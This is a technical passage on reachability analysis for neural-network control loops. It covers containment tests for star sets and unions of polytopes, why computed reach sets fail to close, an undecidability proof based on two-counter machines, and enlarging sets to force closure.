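4. Solve the linear program. If $\hat r \le 1$, containment holds. If $\hat r > \sqrt m$, or if the dual vectors agree up to sign and $\hat r > 1$, it fails.
5. If the question is still open, sample facets of the outer set for a short time. Kulmburg and colleagues also recommend sampling at this point, after the linear program has failed to confirm containment. The tool should use the samples only to refute it.
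6. If no sample refutes containment and $\hat r$ is only slightly above 1, run the exact tree search with a time limit. In Sadraddini and Tedrake's experiments, the linear program never missed a containment when $\hat r$ was above about 1.11, so for larger values the search is unlikely to be worth the time.
7. If the search runs out of time, treat the set as not contained and compute the next one.

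## Testing star sets and unions of sets

Many tools for neural feedback loops store their reach sets as star sets, because a star preserves the relation between state and control when it is propagated through a ReLU network. An exact analysis of the network can split one star into thousands in a single step. A containment test must then compare unions of stars, which is harder than comparing two convex sets.

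### Star sets as AH-polytopes

A star set has a centre $c$, basis vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$ and linear constraints on the coefficients:

$$\Big\{\, c + \textstyle\sum_i \alpha_i v_i \;:\; C\alpha \le d \,\Big\}.$$

The cart from the first example can serve again. After one step from its initial set, the states in which it has just braked form the star

$$\begin{pmatrix} p^+ \\ v^+ \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ -0.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 & 0 \\ -0.5 & 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \alpha_1 \\ \alpha_2 \\ \alpha_3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad -1 \le \alpha_i \le 1, \quad -0.5\alpha_1 - \alpha_2 \le 0.5 .$$

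Here $\alpha_1$ determines the initial position $0.5 + 0.5\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ is the initial velocity, and $\alpha_3$ represents the disturbance. The last inequality expresses the braking condition $p + v \ge 0$. The seven inequalities define an H-polytope in three dimensions, and the star is the image of that polytope under an affine map. The star is therefore an AH-polytope by definition, with the basis vectors as the columns of $G$, and with $C$ and $d$ in place of $H$ and $h$.

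The results for AH-polytopes therefore also apply to stars. Testing whether a star lies in an H-polytope takes one linear program per inequality of the H-polytope. Testing whether it lies in another star is coNP-complete in general, but the linear condition of Sadraddini and Tedrake is sufficient, though not necessary, for containment.

One common case is easy. If the outer star has as many basis vectors as there are state variables and its basis matrix $V$ is invertible, each state determines its coefficients, and the star is the H-polytope

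$$\{\, x : C V^{-1}(x - c) \le d \,\}.$$

Without the disturbance, the cart's star has only the first two basis vectors, and the conversion gives $-1 \le v^+ \le 0$, $-1 \le p^+ + v^+ \le 1$ and $p^+ \ge 0$. These inequalities define a trapezoid, which no zonotope can represent exactly.

Stars fall outside this easy case when the system has disturbances. In *BDD for Complete Characterization of a Safety Violation in Linear Systems*, Goyal, Bergman and Duggirala (2023) note that a disturbance with $m$ components adds $m$ variables and $2m$ constraints to a star at every step. With 12 state variables, three disturbance components and a box as the initial set, a star has 162 variables and 324 constraints after 50 steps. In the linear condition for two such stars, the matrix $\Lambda$ alone has 104,976 entries.

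### How exact analysis multiplies the stars

*Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai and colleagues, 2019) gives an exact algorithm for loops with a linear plant and a ReLU network. At each neuron, the algorithm computes the range of the neuron's input over the current star. If the input cannot change sign, the star stays whole. Otherwise the algorithm cuts the star into a part with non-negative input, which the neuron leaves unchanged, and a part where the neuron outputs zero. Both parts are still stars, because cutting a star with a half-space only adds a constraint on $\alpha$.

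The input to the cart's single neuron ranges from −1 to 2, so the initial star splits in two. One part leads to the braking star above. In the other part the cart coasts, and its next states form a star with centre $(0.5, 0)$, basis vectors $(0.5, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 0.1)$, and the constraint $0.5\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \le -0.5$. Each of these stars may split again at the next step.

For a plant $x^+ = Ax + Bu$, a state star with centre $c$ and basis $V$ may lead to several control stars. Each control star, with centre $\tilde c$ and basis $\tilde V$, uses the same coefficients $\alpha$ as the state star, so the next state star has centre $Ac + B\tilde c$ and basis $AV + B\tilde V$ and keeps the control star's constraints. Recombining state and control this way loses no precision. In an emergency-braking loop that Tran and colleagues analysed, earlier methods based on polyhedra and intervals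 lost the link between state and control, and their enclosures became too loose to use after two steps.

A network with 300 hidden neurons could in principle split a star into $2^{300}$ parts, but actual counts are far smaller. Antal, Ábrahám and Masara (2025), in *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions*, counted the stars for 13 of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. A single pass through a network turned one input star into between 542 and 13,143 output stars. Computing the 13,143 stars took 161 seconds on eight threads, and checking them against the safe set took another 22 seconds. When they removed the upper limit on the aircraft's own speed, one network produced 95,003 stars.

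These counts are for one pass, but in a loop every output star leads to a new input star. If each star split in two just once per step, there would be over a million after 20 steps. Small initial sets help because they cross fewer of the boundaries where neurons switch. Tran and colleagues started their braking loop at a distance of 97 to 97.5 metres and a speed of 25.2 to 25.5 metres per second. The exact analysis finished 50 steps in 831 seconds, although the number of stars grew over time.

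A relaxed analysis instead keeps a single star. For each undecided neuron, it adds one variable and three constraints that confine the neuron's output to a triangle around the true function. In Antal and colleagues' experiments, the relaxed stars had between 33 and 102 variables, while the exact stars all had five, one per network input. The relaxed analysis was usually much faster, but it proved safety for only seven of the 12 networks that the exact analysis proved safe.

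The choice between exact and relaxed analysis also affects the containment test. In a loop without disturbances that starts from a box, each exact star has one variable per state variable. As long as its basis matrix remains invertible, the tool can write the star as inequalities and use it as the outer set in an exact test. The difficulty is that there are many exact stars to compare. A relaxed analysis leaves only one pair of sets to compare at a time, but the outer star has more variables than the state, which is the hard case for testing containment.

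### What star-based tools provide

The documentation for NNV, the best-known star-based tool, lists no ready-made test for whether one star contains another. NNV's *Set Representations* does list a function that tests whether a star contains a point. According to NNV's *Adding New Set Types*, a new kind of set needs only a point test and random sampling to support verification. Tran and colleagues describe NNV as checking whether the sets reached in a bounded number of steps meet the unsafe region, which requires no comparison between steps. The library Verse also has a point test for its stars.

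If a sampled point of the new star lies in none of the earlier stars, their union does not contain the new star, and the sequence has not closed yet. Checking each point against $N$ earlier stars takes at most $N$ small linear programs.

To prove containment, a user can export the stars to other software. The Python library pypolycontain, which accompanies Sadraddini and Tedrake's work, can test whether one polytope lies inside another. NNV can convert a star to a polyhedron or compute a box or zonotope around it. The box or zonotope may be larger than the star, so it can replace only the inner star in the test.

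JuliaReach's *Subset Check* covers more cases. It tests any set against an outer polyhedron one inequality at a time, if the software can list the polyhedron's inequalities. It also has a procedure for unions.

### Why unions are harder

A set can lie in a union of sets without lying in any one of them, as the interval $[0.05, 1.2]$ did in an earlier example. Testing containment in each set separately misses such cases, however accurate each test is.

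The same problem came up in database research. Srivastava (1993), in *Subsumption and indexing in constraint query languages with linear arithmetic constraints*, studied a query language in which each stored fact is a convex polyhedron. A program keeps deriving new facts until they add nothing to the old ones, which is the same stopping condition as the union rule. One example program averages pairs of numbers, so from the stored intervals $[0, 5]$ and $[5, 10]$ it derives $[2.5, 7.5]$, which is contained in their union but not in either interval alone. The program stops after one iteration if it tests new facts against the union, but runs forever if it has no containment test.

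Srivastava proved that testing whether a polyhedron lies in a union of polyhedra is coNP-complete, even when all of them come as inequalities. For a single outer polyhedron in this form, a few linear programs would be enough. The proof translates a logical formula into a union of regions. Each logical variable becomes a coordinate, which is negative if the variable is true and non-negative if it is false. Take the formula

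$$(A \text{ and } B) \;\text{ or }\; (\text{not } A) \;\text{ or }\; (\text{not } B).$$

Its three parts correspond to the lower-left quadrant, the right half of the plane and the upper half. They cover the square $[-10, 10]^2$ because the formula is true for all values of $A$ and $B$. Without the last part, the formula is false when $A$ is true and $B$ is false, so the upper-left quadrant is not covered. Deciding whether such a formula is always true is coNP-complete, even if each part combines at most three variables. Testing containment in a union is therefore hard even if each member has at most three inequalities.

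The proof needs one dimension per logical variable. If the dimension is fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, because the boundaries of the members cut the space into a polynomial number of cells and a tool can test one point in each. For example, 200 quadrilaterals in the plane have 800 sides, and the lines through those sides form at most 320,401 cells. In $n$ dimensions the number of cells can grow like the $n$-th power of the number of inequalities, so this method is of little use for a quadrotor with 12 state variables.

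### Algorithms for containment in a union

The method that requires the least computation tests the new set against each member of the union separately. With $N$ members, this takes at most $N$ tests, and a positive answer always proves that the union contains the new set. JuliaReach begins with this check.

If no single member is enough, the tool can subtract the members one by one. Let $S$ be the new set, and let a member have the inequalities $a_i \cdot x \le b_i$ for $i = 1, \dots, q$. The part of $S$ outside this member consists of the pieces

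$$S_i = \{\, x \in S : a_1 \cdot x \le b_1, \;\dots,\; a_{i-1} \cdot x \le b_{i-1}, \; a_i \cdot x > b_i \,\}.$$

Each piece is convex, no two overlap, and many are usually empty. The tool repeats the procedure on the nonempty pieces with the next member of the union. If no pieces are left after the last member, $S$ lies in the union.

Suppose $S$ is the square $[0, 2]^2$ and the first member of the union is $[1, 3]^2$. Subtracting this member from $S$ leaves an L-shaped region, which the formula splits into the strip with $x_1 < 1$ and the small square with $x_1 \ge 1$ and $x_2 < 1$. A second member, $[-1, 1] \times [-1, 3]$, contains the strip, and a third, $[0, 3] \times [-1, 1]$, contains the small square, so the union contains $S$.

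Stars suit this procedure because the inner set needs no conversion. Each cut adds one constraint on $\alpha$, and only the outer members must be given as inequalities. In the worst case, each outer member multiplies the number of pieces. Srivastava's version solves on the order of $q^{N+1}$ linear programs if no set has more than $q$ inequalities.

Another approach searches directly for an uncovered point. A point lies outside the union exactly when it violates at least one inequality of every member. The tool can pick one inequality per member, solve a linear program to check whether some point of $S$ violates all of them, and repeat this for every combination. For $N$ members with at most $q$ inequalities each, this takes at most $q^N$ linear programs. For 50 boxes in 12 dimensions, that is $24^{50}$, or about $10^{69}$.

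A mixed-integer program can search the same combinations without listing them all. For inequality $j$ of member $i$, a variable $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if the program selects that inequality for violation and 0 otherwise. With a sufficiently large constant $M$, the program is

$$\max\, s \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \in S, \quad a_{ij} \cdot x \ge b_{ij} + s - M(1 - \delta_{ij}), \quad \textstyle\sum_j \delta_{ij} = 1, \quad \delta_{ij} \in \{0, 1\}.$$

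The union contains $S$ exactly when the maximum is at most 0. Any point with $s > 0$ proves that containment fails, so the solver can stop as soon as it finds one. It can also discard many combinations at once by proving that none of them gives a positive $s$, but its running time is still exponential in the worst case.

The stars that come from one split share a face, so the maximum is often exactly 0, and a small rounding error can change the answer. Requiring a violation of at least some small $\varepsilon$ would be unsafe in a containment test, because the test would miss any part of $S$ that sticks out by less than $\varepsilon$. Goyal and colleagues use such a margin for a different purpose, to negate inequalities when they classify safety violations.

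Srivastava expects subtraction to be faster when containment holds, because it can stop once a few members cover the set. Trying combinations should be faster when containment fails, because the search ends at the first uncovered point. Since the answer is unknown in advance, Srivastava suggests alternating between the two until one finishes.

Both methods get much faster if the tool first removes members that do not touch the new set. Srivastava stores a bounding box for each member in a spatial index, a data structure that quickly finds the boxes overlapping a given box. JuliaReach also drops disjoint members by default. Removing these members matters most after an exact analysis, where the new set is a union and each of its stars needs a test. With 1,000 stars per step, the tenth step has 10 million pairs of new and old stars, but the stars in most pairs may be far apart.

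A reachability tool can drop each new star that the stored stars already cover, even before the whole new set passes the test. Srivastava's database programs similarly discard each new fact that the stored facts already cover, and Frehse's algorithm in SpaceEx drops sets in much the same way. Dropping stars can also slow the growth in their number, because a dropped star never splits again.

### Why the convex hull is not a substitute

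Replacing the union with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, gives the tool only one outer set to test against, but the hull may contain unsafe states that are in none of the computed sets. In the earlier example with a cross-shaped invariant set, the union consisted of $[-1, 1]^2$ and $[-1.5, 1.5] \times [-0.5, 0.5]$. The point $(1.2, 0.7)$ is in neither box but is in their hull. If that point is unsafe, a safety check of the hull fails even though the loop never reaches the point.

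A more serious problem is that containment in the hull does not prove that the loop stays there. Consider

$$x^+ = u, \qquad u = 4 - 2\max(0, x) - 2\max(0, -x),$$

which is the same as $x^+ = 4 - 2|x|$. From the initial state 3, the loop moves to −2 and then to 0. The hull of the first two states is $[-2, 3]$, and it contains the third. A tool that stopped here would report that the state stays in $[-2, 3]$ forever, but the next state is 4. The error has nothing to do with loose enclosures, since all three computed states are exact.

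The union rule works because the tool has already computed the successors of every state in the union. It has not computed successors for the states that the hull adds. This would not matter if the closed-loop map were affine, because an affine map sends a weighted average of states to the same weighted average of their successors. The successors of the hull would therefore lie in the hull of the successors. But a ReLU network is only piecewise affine, and here the pieces meet at the state 0.

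The hull can still be a candidate invariant set. The tool computes an enclosure of the hull's successors and tests whether it lies inside the hull. In the example, $[-2, 3]$ leads to $[-2, 4]$, so the test correctly fails. If the test succeeds, the hull is invariant, and the loop is safe provided the hull contains $X_0$ and avoids the unsafe set. This test compares two convex sets, but containment may again be difficult to check because the hull of several AH-polytopes is another AH-polytope, usually with more variables than the state has.

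A tool can skip the separate check if it forms the hull at every step and computes the next set from it, because that set then also covers the successors of the states the hull added. Tran and colleagues judged that the exact convex hull of many stars would take too much computation, so their faster algorithm encloses the stars in a box, which requires solving two linear programs per state variable for each star. This reduced the time for 50 steps of the braking loop from 831 to 104 seconds. The bounds were almost exact for the first 45 steps and slightly loose for the last five. The sequence is also stepwise, and with two state variables, comparing the boxes from two steps means comparing four pairs of numbers.

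## Why the reach sets often never close

A containment test can succeed only if the computed sets stop gaining new states, and in many runs they never do. Often the enclosures are too loose, and tighter bounds would help. But even the exact reach sets of a safe loop can keep gaining new states forever.

### Enclosures that grow while the loop contracts

The earlier scalar loop, whose network computes $u = -0.5x$, follows $x^+ = 0.5x + w$ with $|w| \le 0.1$. If it starts from $[1, 2]$, a tool that bounds state and control separately adds the intervals $[1, 2]$ for the state, $[-1, -0.5]$ for the control and $[-0.1, 0.1]$ for the disturbance, and gets $[-0.1, 1.6]$. Its next two sets are $[-1.0, 1.75]$ and $[-1.975, 2.35]$, while the true reach sets for the same three steps are $[0.4, 1.1]$, $[0.1, 0.65]$ and $[-0.05, 0.425]$. At each step, the loop halves the width of the true set and the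 disturbance adds 0.2, whereas the tool multiplies the width of its enclosure by 1.5 and adds the same 0.2. The enclosure's lower end falls at every step, so no set is contained in an earlier one and the sequence never closes.

A simple recursion describes such runs. Let $r$ be the radius of the enclosure, meaning half its width, and suppose that one step of the computation turns it into

$$r^+ = \lambda r + e .$$

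The factor $\lambda$ covers everything that scales with the size of the set, and $e$ covers what each step adds regardless of size, such as the disturbance. If the centre stays where it is, the new interval lies inside the old one exactly when $\lambda r + e \le r$. For $e > 0$ this requires

$$\lambda < 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad r \ge \frac{e}{1 - \lambda}.$$

If the centre moves by $\delta$ in the step, $e + \delta$ replaces $e$ in the second condition.

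With exact bounds, the scalar loop has $\lambda = 0.5$ and $e = 0.1$, so every interval centered at 0 with a radius of at least 0.2 is invariant. With separate bounds, $\lambda$ is 1.5 and no interval passes the containment test. The run with slope $\alpha = 0$ for both neurons, which added 0.1 at each end, was the borderline case $\lambda = 1$. A $\lambda$ just below 1 is still a problem because the smallest interval that passes is wide and may well contain unsafe states. For $e = 0.1$, its radius is 1 at $\lambda = 0.9$ and 10 at $\lambda = 0.99$.

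For boxes in several dimensions, $r$ becomes a list of radii and $\lambda$ becomes a matrix $M$ with non-negative entries. If every entry of $e$ is positive, a box that closes in one step exists exactly when all eigenvalues of $M$ have absolute value below 1. When this holds, the smallest such box has radii $(I - M)^{-1} e$.

When $\lambda$ is 1 or more, every enclosure is larger than the one before, so no single earlier set can contain it, though a union of earlier sets with different centres occasionally can. The problem is easy to recognise because the computed sets widen while simulated trajectories from the same initial states stay together.

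### What makes the enclosures grow

The containment test fails on the scalar loop because separate bounds on state and control ignore the dependence between them. For a plant $x^+ = ax + bu$ with control $u = -kx$, each step scales the width of the set by $|a - bk|$, but separate bounds give $|a| + |bk|$. With $a = 1.2$ and $bk = 1$, the true set shrinks to a fifth of its size at every step, while the computed enclosure more than doubles. If the plant is not stable without control ($|a| \ge 1$), reach sets computed from separate bounds can never close, and a stronger controller makes them grow faster. *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) likewise notes that crude bounds on the interaction between plant and network easily lose the controller's stabilising effect, which any proof of invariance needs.

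Everett and colleagues measured how much this matters on a double integrator, a simple model of position and velocity, with a small ReLU network as controller. They compared the area of each method's enclosure after five steps with that of the smallest box around simulated states. Bounding the network and plant separately gave an enclosure about 650,000 times too large. Using the same kind of neuron bounds but keeping the link between state and control reduced this factor to about 1,600, and a slower method based on semidefinite programming reduced it to about 200. Splitting the initial set into 16 pieces lowered the last two factors to 35 and 13.

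Spread evenly over five steps and two dimensions, these ratios are excess growth factors per step of 3.8 for separate bounds, 2.1 and 1.7 for the joint methods, and 1.4 and 1.3 with the pieces. An enclosure shrinks only if the loop contracts by more than this factor. At 2.1, the true reach sets would have to lose more than half their width at every step.

When a controller chooses between a few commands, the analysis loses the dependence of the command on the state in another way. Jiang (2023), in *Verifying AI-Controlled Hybrid Systems*, analysed a thermostat whose network switches a heater on or off. Simulated temperatures stayed within the limits, but the computed sets crossed the lower limit. Jiang attributes this to the yes-or-no output, because the analysis applies a command to the whole set, including states for which the network would have chosen the other command.

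The effect was worse in Jiang's model of a nuclear reactor, where a network decides which of two cooling rods to insert. With the rods unchanged, a temperature difference between two trajectories grows by about 10% per time unit, so only well-timed commands keep the temperature in range. The analysis followed a single branch until time 10. Then the temperature interval included a switching threshold, and the analysis had to follow several commands at once. The number of branches rose from 3 to 38 in six steps, and the reach sets soon entered both unsafe regions, although the simulated trajectories avoided them.

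Loose bounds on the neurons also raise $\lambda$. When a neuron's input ranges over $[a, b]$ with $a < 0 < b$, the upper line lies above the true output by up to $-ab/(b - a)$. For the range $[-r, r]$ this gap is $r/2$, so the error grows in proportion to the set. If the input cannot change sign, the error is zero. A small set that crosses no switching boundary therefore contracts as the loop does, even when a large set around the same point diverges. Using a small set does not help in the scalar loop, because both neurons switch at 0, where the loop settles.

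The neuron errors accumulate from layer to layer. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, passed zonotopes through ordinary networks of different depths and compared the resulting enclosures with sampled outputs. The enclosure was 1.08 times the sampled size for two layers and 1.38 times for eight. If every step of a loop widened the set by a factor of 1.38, the true contraction factor would have to be below 0.72 for the enclosure to shrink. The number of inputs had an even larger effect. The enclosure was 1.77 times the sampled size with 20 inputs and 360 times with 100, although only two inputs entered the learned function nonlinearly.

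Fingerhut and colleagues also trained networks to predict the next state of a system of water tanks and applied them repeatedly. The zonotope enclosure diverged for an ordinary eight-layer network, while the enclosure for their own architecture stayed close to the sampled states. These networks model the plant rather than control it, but repeated enclosure works the same way for controllers.

### The wrapping effect

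Even with exact bounds on the network, the shape chosen for the enclosures can make them grow. For example, a loop in the plane might rotate the state by 45 degrees and shrink it by 10% at every step. From the square $[-1, 1]^2$, the first reach set is a smaller square with its corners on the axes, 1.27 from the centre. At the second step the square is upright again with half-width 0.81, so it lies inside the initial set and the return rule applies.

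A tool that works with boxes misses this because it must enclose the tilted square in an upright one of half-width 1.27, and the next step rotates the added corners too. The half-width grows to 1.62 at the second step and about 11 after ten, by which time the true set has shrunk to about a third of its initial size. In the recursion, $M$ contains the absolute values of the rotation's entries, and its largest eigenvalue is $0.9\sqrt{2} \approx 1.27$. Zonotopes avoid this growth, called the wrapping effect, here because a linear map sends a zonotope exactly to another zonotope.

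Some works use the term more broadly. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, a 2022 paper, applies it to any error that accumulates over time, and separately names "shape mismatch" between the template and the true reach set as a source of error. The distinction is useful when looking for a cause. In Jiang's thermostat, wrapping was weak because the dynamics contain no rotation and the analysis always restarts from the initial set, but the computed sets still left the safe range.

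A common mismatch occurs in models with positions and velocities. If $p^+ = p + v$, no box that includes a nonzero velocity is invariant, whatever the controller does. If the box includes a positive velocity, it also includes the state with that velocity at the largest position, which leaves the box at the next step. Negative velocities cause the same problem at the smallest position. An invariant set has to exclude such corners, for example with a slanted side that allows high speeds only away from the edge. Harapanahalli and colleagues note that boxes are unsuitable in many applications, and they used parallelotopes for a pair of vehicles with such dynamics.

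Zonotope tools reintroduce wrapping when they reduce the number of generators. A typical method replaces many short generators with a box around their sum. This leaves the set's extent along the axes unchanged but adds corners, which later steps can turn towards the axes. Frequent reduction therefore raises $\lambda$ even if every other operation is exact.

### Exact sets that only approach their limit

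Tighter enclosures do not always help. Started from $[1, 2]$ with exact sets, the scalar loop has

$$R_k = \big[\, -0.2 + 1.2 \cdot 0.5^k,\;\; 0.2 + 1.8 \cdot 0.5^k \,\big].$$

The lower end decreases toward its limit of −0.2 at every step but never reaches it, so each reach set contains states that no earlier one did. After 20 steps the lower end is about a millionth above the limit, and the union rule still fails. Yet the loop is safe if the unsafe states lie below −1, because its state never leaves $[-0.2, 2]$.

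The reach sets do not close even without the disturbance. They are then $[0.5, 1]$, $[0.25, 0.5]$ and so on, which shrink towards 0 but never contain it. In many control tasks, the loop likewise starts away from its target and approaches it without reaching it.

The reach sets can also fail to close when the system starts at the target. With the disturbance restored, the reach sets from the single state 0 have radii 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and 0.1875, which grow towards 0.2, the radius of the smallest invariant interval. Exact sets around a fixed centre therefore close at the first step if their initial radius is larger than $e/(1-\lambda)$, but if it is smaller, they grow at every step and never close. Small initial sets reduce the number of stars in an exact analysis but make this kind of failure more likely.

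A proof does not need the sets to reach their limit if they approach it from outside. Harapanahalli and colleagues construct nested families of boxes that shrink towards a smallest box, which they reach only as time goes to infinity. Each box in a family is already invariant, so a proof can use any of them.

During a run, the two kinds of failure differ in their overhang, which is how far each new set extends past the earlier ones. When exact sets approach a limit, the overhang shrinks at each step. From the state 0, the containment factors between successive sets, starting with the first two radii, are 1.5, 1.17, 1.07 and 1.03. When loose bounds make the enclosures diverge, the overhang stays constant or grows. The containment factor alone is not always enough to distinguish them, because it also tends to 1 in the borderline case $\lambda = 1$, where the radius grows without limit.

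A little over-approximation can even help a run close. If a tool rounds both ends of the interval outward to one decimal place at every step, the run from $[1, 2]$ reaches $[-0.2, 0.4]$ at step 4 and $[-0.2, 0.3]$ at step 5, and it closes because the step 5 interval lies inside the step 4 interval.

### States that drift or rotate

In some loops, the reach sets keep moving because part of the state never settles. The positions of two cars on a motorway keep increasing even if the controller holds the gap between them steady. At 30 metres per second and with steps of 0.1 seconds, each reach set lies three metres further along the road than the last. If the initial positions span ten metres, the set at step 4 no longer overlaps the initial one. The ranges of speed and gap may have closed, but a containment test on the full state still fails at every step. Dropping the absolute position, as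 the diagonal strip of Bacci and colleagues does, removes the drift.

Drift can also come from how the model represents the state. A vehicle circling a point faces the same way after every lap, but if the model counts the angle without resetting it, the recorded heading rises by 360 degrees per lap. Jiang's reactor has two clocks that record how long ago the controller last used each rod. Both rise until a reset, so in any branch that never uses one of the rods, that rod's clock grows without limit.

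Disturbances can make a coordinate drift in both directions. If a controller regulates a vehicle's speed but ignores its position along the road, small speed errors add up. In the simplest model, $p^+ = p + w$ with $|w| \le 0.1$, the exact reach set grows by 0.1 at each end at every step. This is the recursion with $\lambda = 1$ again, but here the growth comes from the disturbance rather than from over-approximation. No bounded invariant set exists, so better bounds on the network cannot produce one.

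Rotation without contraction keeps the state bounded but still prevents the reach sets from closing. Suppose the loop rotates the plane by one radian, about 57 degrees, at every step, and starts from the square $[-1, 1]^2$. The corners move around a circle of radius $\sqrt{2}$. Each rotated square touches this circle only at its own four corners, and no corner ever returns to an earlier corner's position, because a quarter turn is not a rational number of radians. Every reach set therefore contains four states that no earlier set contains. The disc bounded by the circle is invariant and contains every reach set, but it is not one of the computed sets.

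Even slight contraction changes this. If the loop also shrinks the state by 1% per step, after 35 steps the corners lie within distance 1 of the centre, so the set fits inside the initial square. An exact computation therefore stops by step 35. A box-based computation still diverges, because wrapping enlarges the box by 37% per step.

### When the containment test is at fault

A sequence may also have closed without the tool detecting it, because an approximate test missed the containment or because the tool compared the new set with individual sets rather than with their union. The run then looks much like one that is close to closing, with containment factors slightly above 1 at step after step.

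Sampling helps to show whether the new set really leaves the earlier sets or the containment test is too weak to prove that it doesn't. If thousands of points from the new set all lie in earlier sets, the test is the most likely cause of the failure, and an exact test or a test against the union of the earlier sets is worth the extra time.

### Why no stopping test always succeeds

Better bounds, shapes and tests can remove many of these failures, but no method can remove them all. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that no algorithm can decide, for every neural feedback loop, whether it reaches a given set of states. Their proof uses the trivial plant $P(x, u) = u$, which makes the network's output the next state.

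They show that such a loop can imitate a two-counter machine. This very simple computer has a program of numbered lines and two counters that hold non-negative whole numbers. Each line except the last increases a counter by 1, decreases it by 1 unless it is already 0, or jumps to another line if a counter is 0. The last line stops the machine. Two-counter machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops.

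The loop's state is $(q, c_0, c_1)$, where $q$ is the number of the current line and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the counters. The network has to compute the machine's next state from the present one. To do this, it first detects which line is active. For line $\ell$, a few neurons compute

$$h = \max(0,\, q - \ell + 1), \qquad a_\ell = \max\big(0,\; h - 2\max(0,\, h - 1)\big).$$

For whole numbers $q$, the result $a_\ell$ is 1 if $q = \ell$ and 0 otherwise. The instructions are then easy to express with ReLU neurons. For the first counter, for example:

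- An increase gives $c_0^+ = c_0 + a_\ell$ and $q^+ = q + a_\ell$.
- A decrease gives $c_0^+ = \max(0,\, c_0 - a_\ell)$ and $q^+ = q + a_\ell$.
- A jump to line $\ell'$ leaves the counters alone and gives $q^+ = q + a_\ell + (\ell' - \ell - 1)\max(0,\, a_\ell - c_0)$. The last term is nonzero only if line $\ell$ is active and the counter is 0.

The network evaluates all lines in parallel. Every inactive line returns the state unchanged, so for a program with $n$ lines, including the stop line, the network adds the $n - 1$ results from the other lines and subtracts $n - 2$ copies of the old state, which leaves the new state. When $q$ reaches the stop line, no other line is active and the state no longer changes. If the unsafe set consists of all states with $q$ at the stop line, the loop starting from $(0, 0, 0)$ is unsafe exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that decided safety for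 all such loops would therefore decide which programs stop, and no such algorithm exists.

The networks in this proof are small by current standards, with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights. Schilling and Zimmermann also show that a single hidden layer is enough if the state can have more coordinates. The shallower network takes seven steps to reproduce one step of the original, and an extra group of coordinates records which of the seven is current.

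For example, suppose a loop runs a short program in which line 0 increases the first counter by 1, line 1 jumps back to line 0 if the second counter is 0, and line 2 stops. The loop visits $(0,0,0)$, $(1,1,0)$, $(0,1,0)$, $(1,2,0)$ and so on. The second counter is always 0, so the program never reaches line 2 and the loop is safe. Each reach set is a single state that the tool can compute exactly, so a containment test only has to check whether that state has occurred before. The test never succeeds, because the first counter keeps growing and no state repeats. A person can easily see that the line number $q$ stays below 2, but for other programs the reason may be arbitrarily hard to find.

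The theorem limits every sound stopping test, including those that do not use containment. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that, for a broad class of plants that includes linear ones with several modes and rational coefficients, an algorithm can find every unsafe loop by computing the exact reach sets one step at a time and checking each against the unsafe set. If a sound test could also confirm every safe loop after finitely many steps, running it alongside this search would always determine whether a loop is safe. That would contradict the theorem, so every sound test fails to confirm some safe loops, however accurate its sets and however long it runs.

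No algorithm can predict for every sequence whether it will close. The sequence for a two-counter machine closes if the machine's program stops or returns to an earlier state. Any program can be rewritten to count its own steps, so that it never returns to an earlier state and its sequence closes exactly when it stops. Predicting closure would then solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. For the same reason, no general rule can set a time limit after which a sequence that is still open is certain never to close.

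The theorem does not show that any particular drone or car controller is hard to verify. The machine relies on exact whole numbers, which disturbances would corrupt, and its counters can grow without limit. However, bounding the numbers alone would not make the problem decidable. Schilling and Zimmermann cite an older result by Siegelmann and Sontag, who proved a similar theorem for networks whose neurons never output more than 1.

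## How to make the sequence close

Remedies for a sequence that does not close range from adding one enclosure step to changing how the tool computes every set. It makes sense to start with those that take the least work, even before the cause is certain.

### Enlarging a late set

When the exact reach sets keep approaching a limit, the tool can deliberately enlarge one of them past that limit. The scalar loop $x^+ = 0.5x + w$ with $|w| \le 0.1$, started from $[1, 2]$, has the reach set $[-0.125, 0.3125]$ at step 4. The next set is $[-0.1625, 0.25625]$, which extends past the step 4 set on the left. If the tool replaces the step 4 set with the larger interval $[-0.25, 0.3125]$, the next set is $[-0.225, 0.25625]$, which lies inside the larger interval. The computation can then stop, because the state never leaves $[-0.25, 2]$.

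The enlarged set still contains all successors of the step 3 set, and the tool computes the next set from the enlarged one, so the sequence remains stepwise. Bagnara, Hill and Zaffanella, in *Applications of Polyhedral Computations*, state the general principle that a set containing the initial states and all its own successors contains every reachable state. The tool can produce this set by any method, even guessing, as long as the set passes the test. A failed attempt adds one enclosure step and one containment test, after which the tool returns to the original set and continues.

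The overhang shows how much to enlarge. Let $h$ be the distance by which the next set sticks out at one end, and suppose the loop shrinks distances by a factor $\lambda$ per step. Moving that end out by $\varepsilon$ also moves the end of the next set out by $\lambda\varepsilon$, so containment requires

$$\varepsilon \ge h + \lambda\varepsilon, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \varepsilon \ge \frac{h}{1-\lambda}.$$

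In the example, $h = 0.0375$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, so 0.075 is enough. If $\lambda$ is unknown, the ratio of two successive overhangs gives an estimate. In several dimensions, a simple approach is to scale the whole set about its centre by a few percent and double the percentage after each failure.

Müller and colleagues measured the effect of enlarging the set on their networks, which repeat one layer until the result settles. Their tool enlarges the set by a percentage and by a fixed amount each time it simplifies the list of generators. For a network with 87 neurons in the repeated layer, the tool found a containment for all 100 test images with the enlargement and for only 50 without it. They explain that a set's absolute tightness matters less than how much it shrinks in the next step, and a set that is already tight has little room to shrink.

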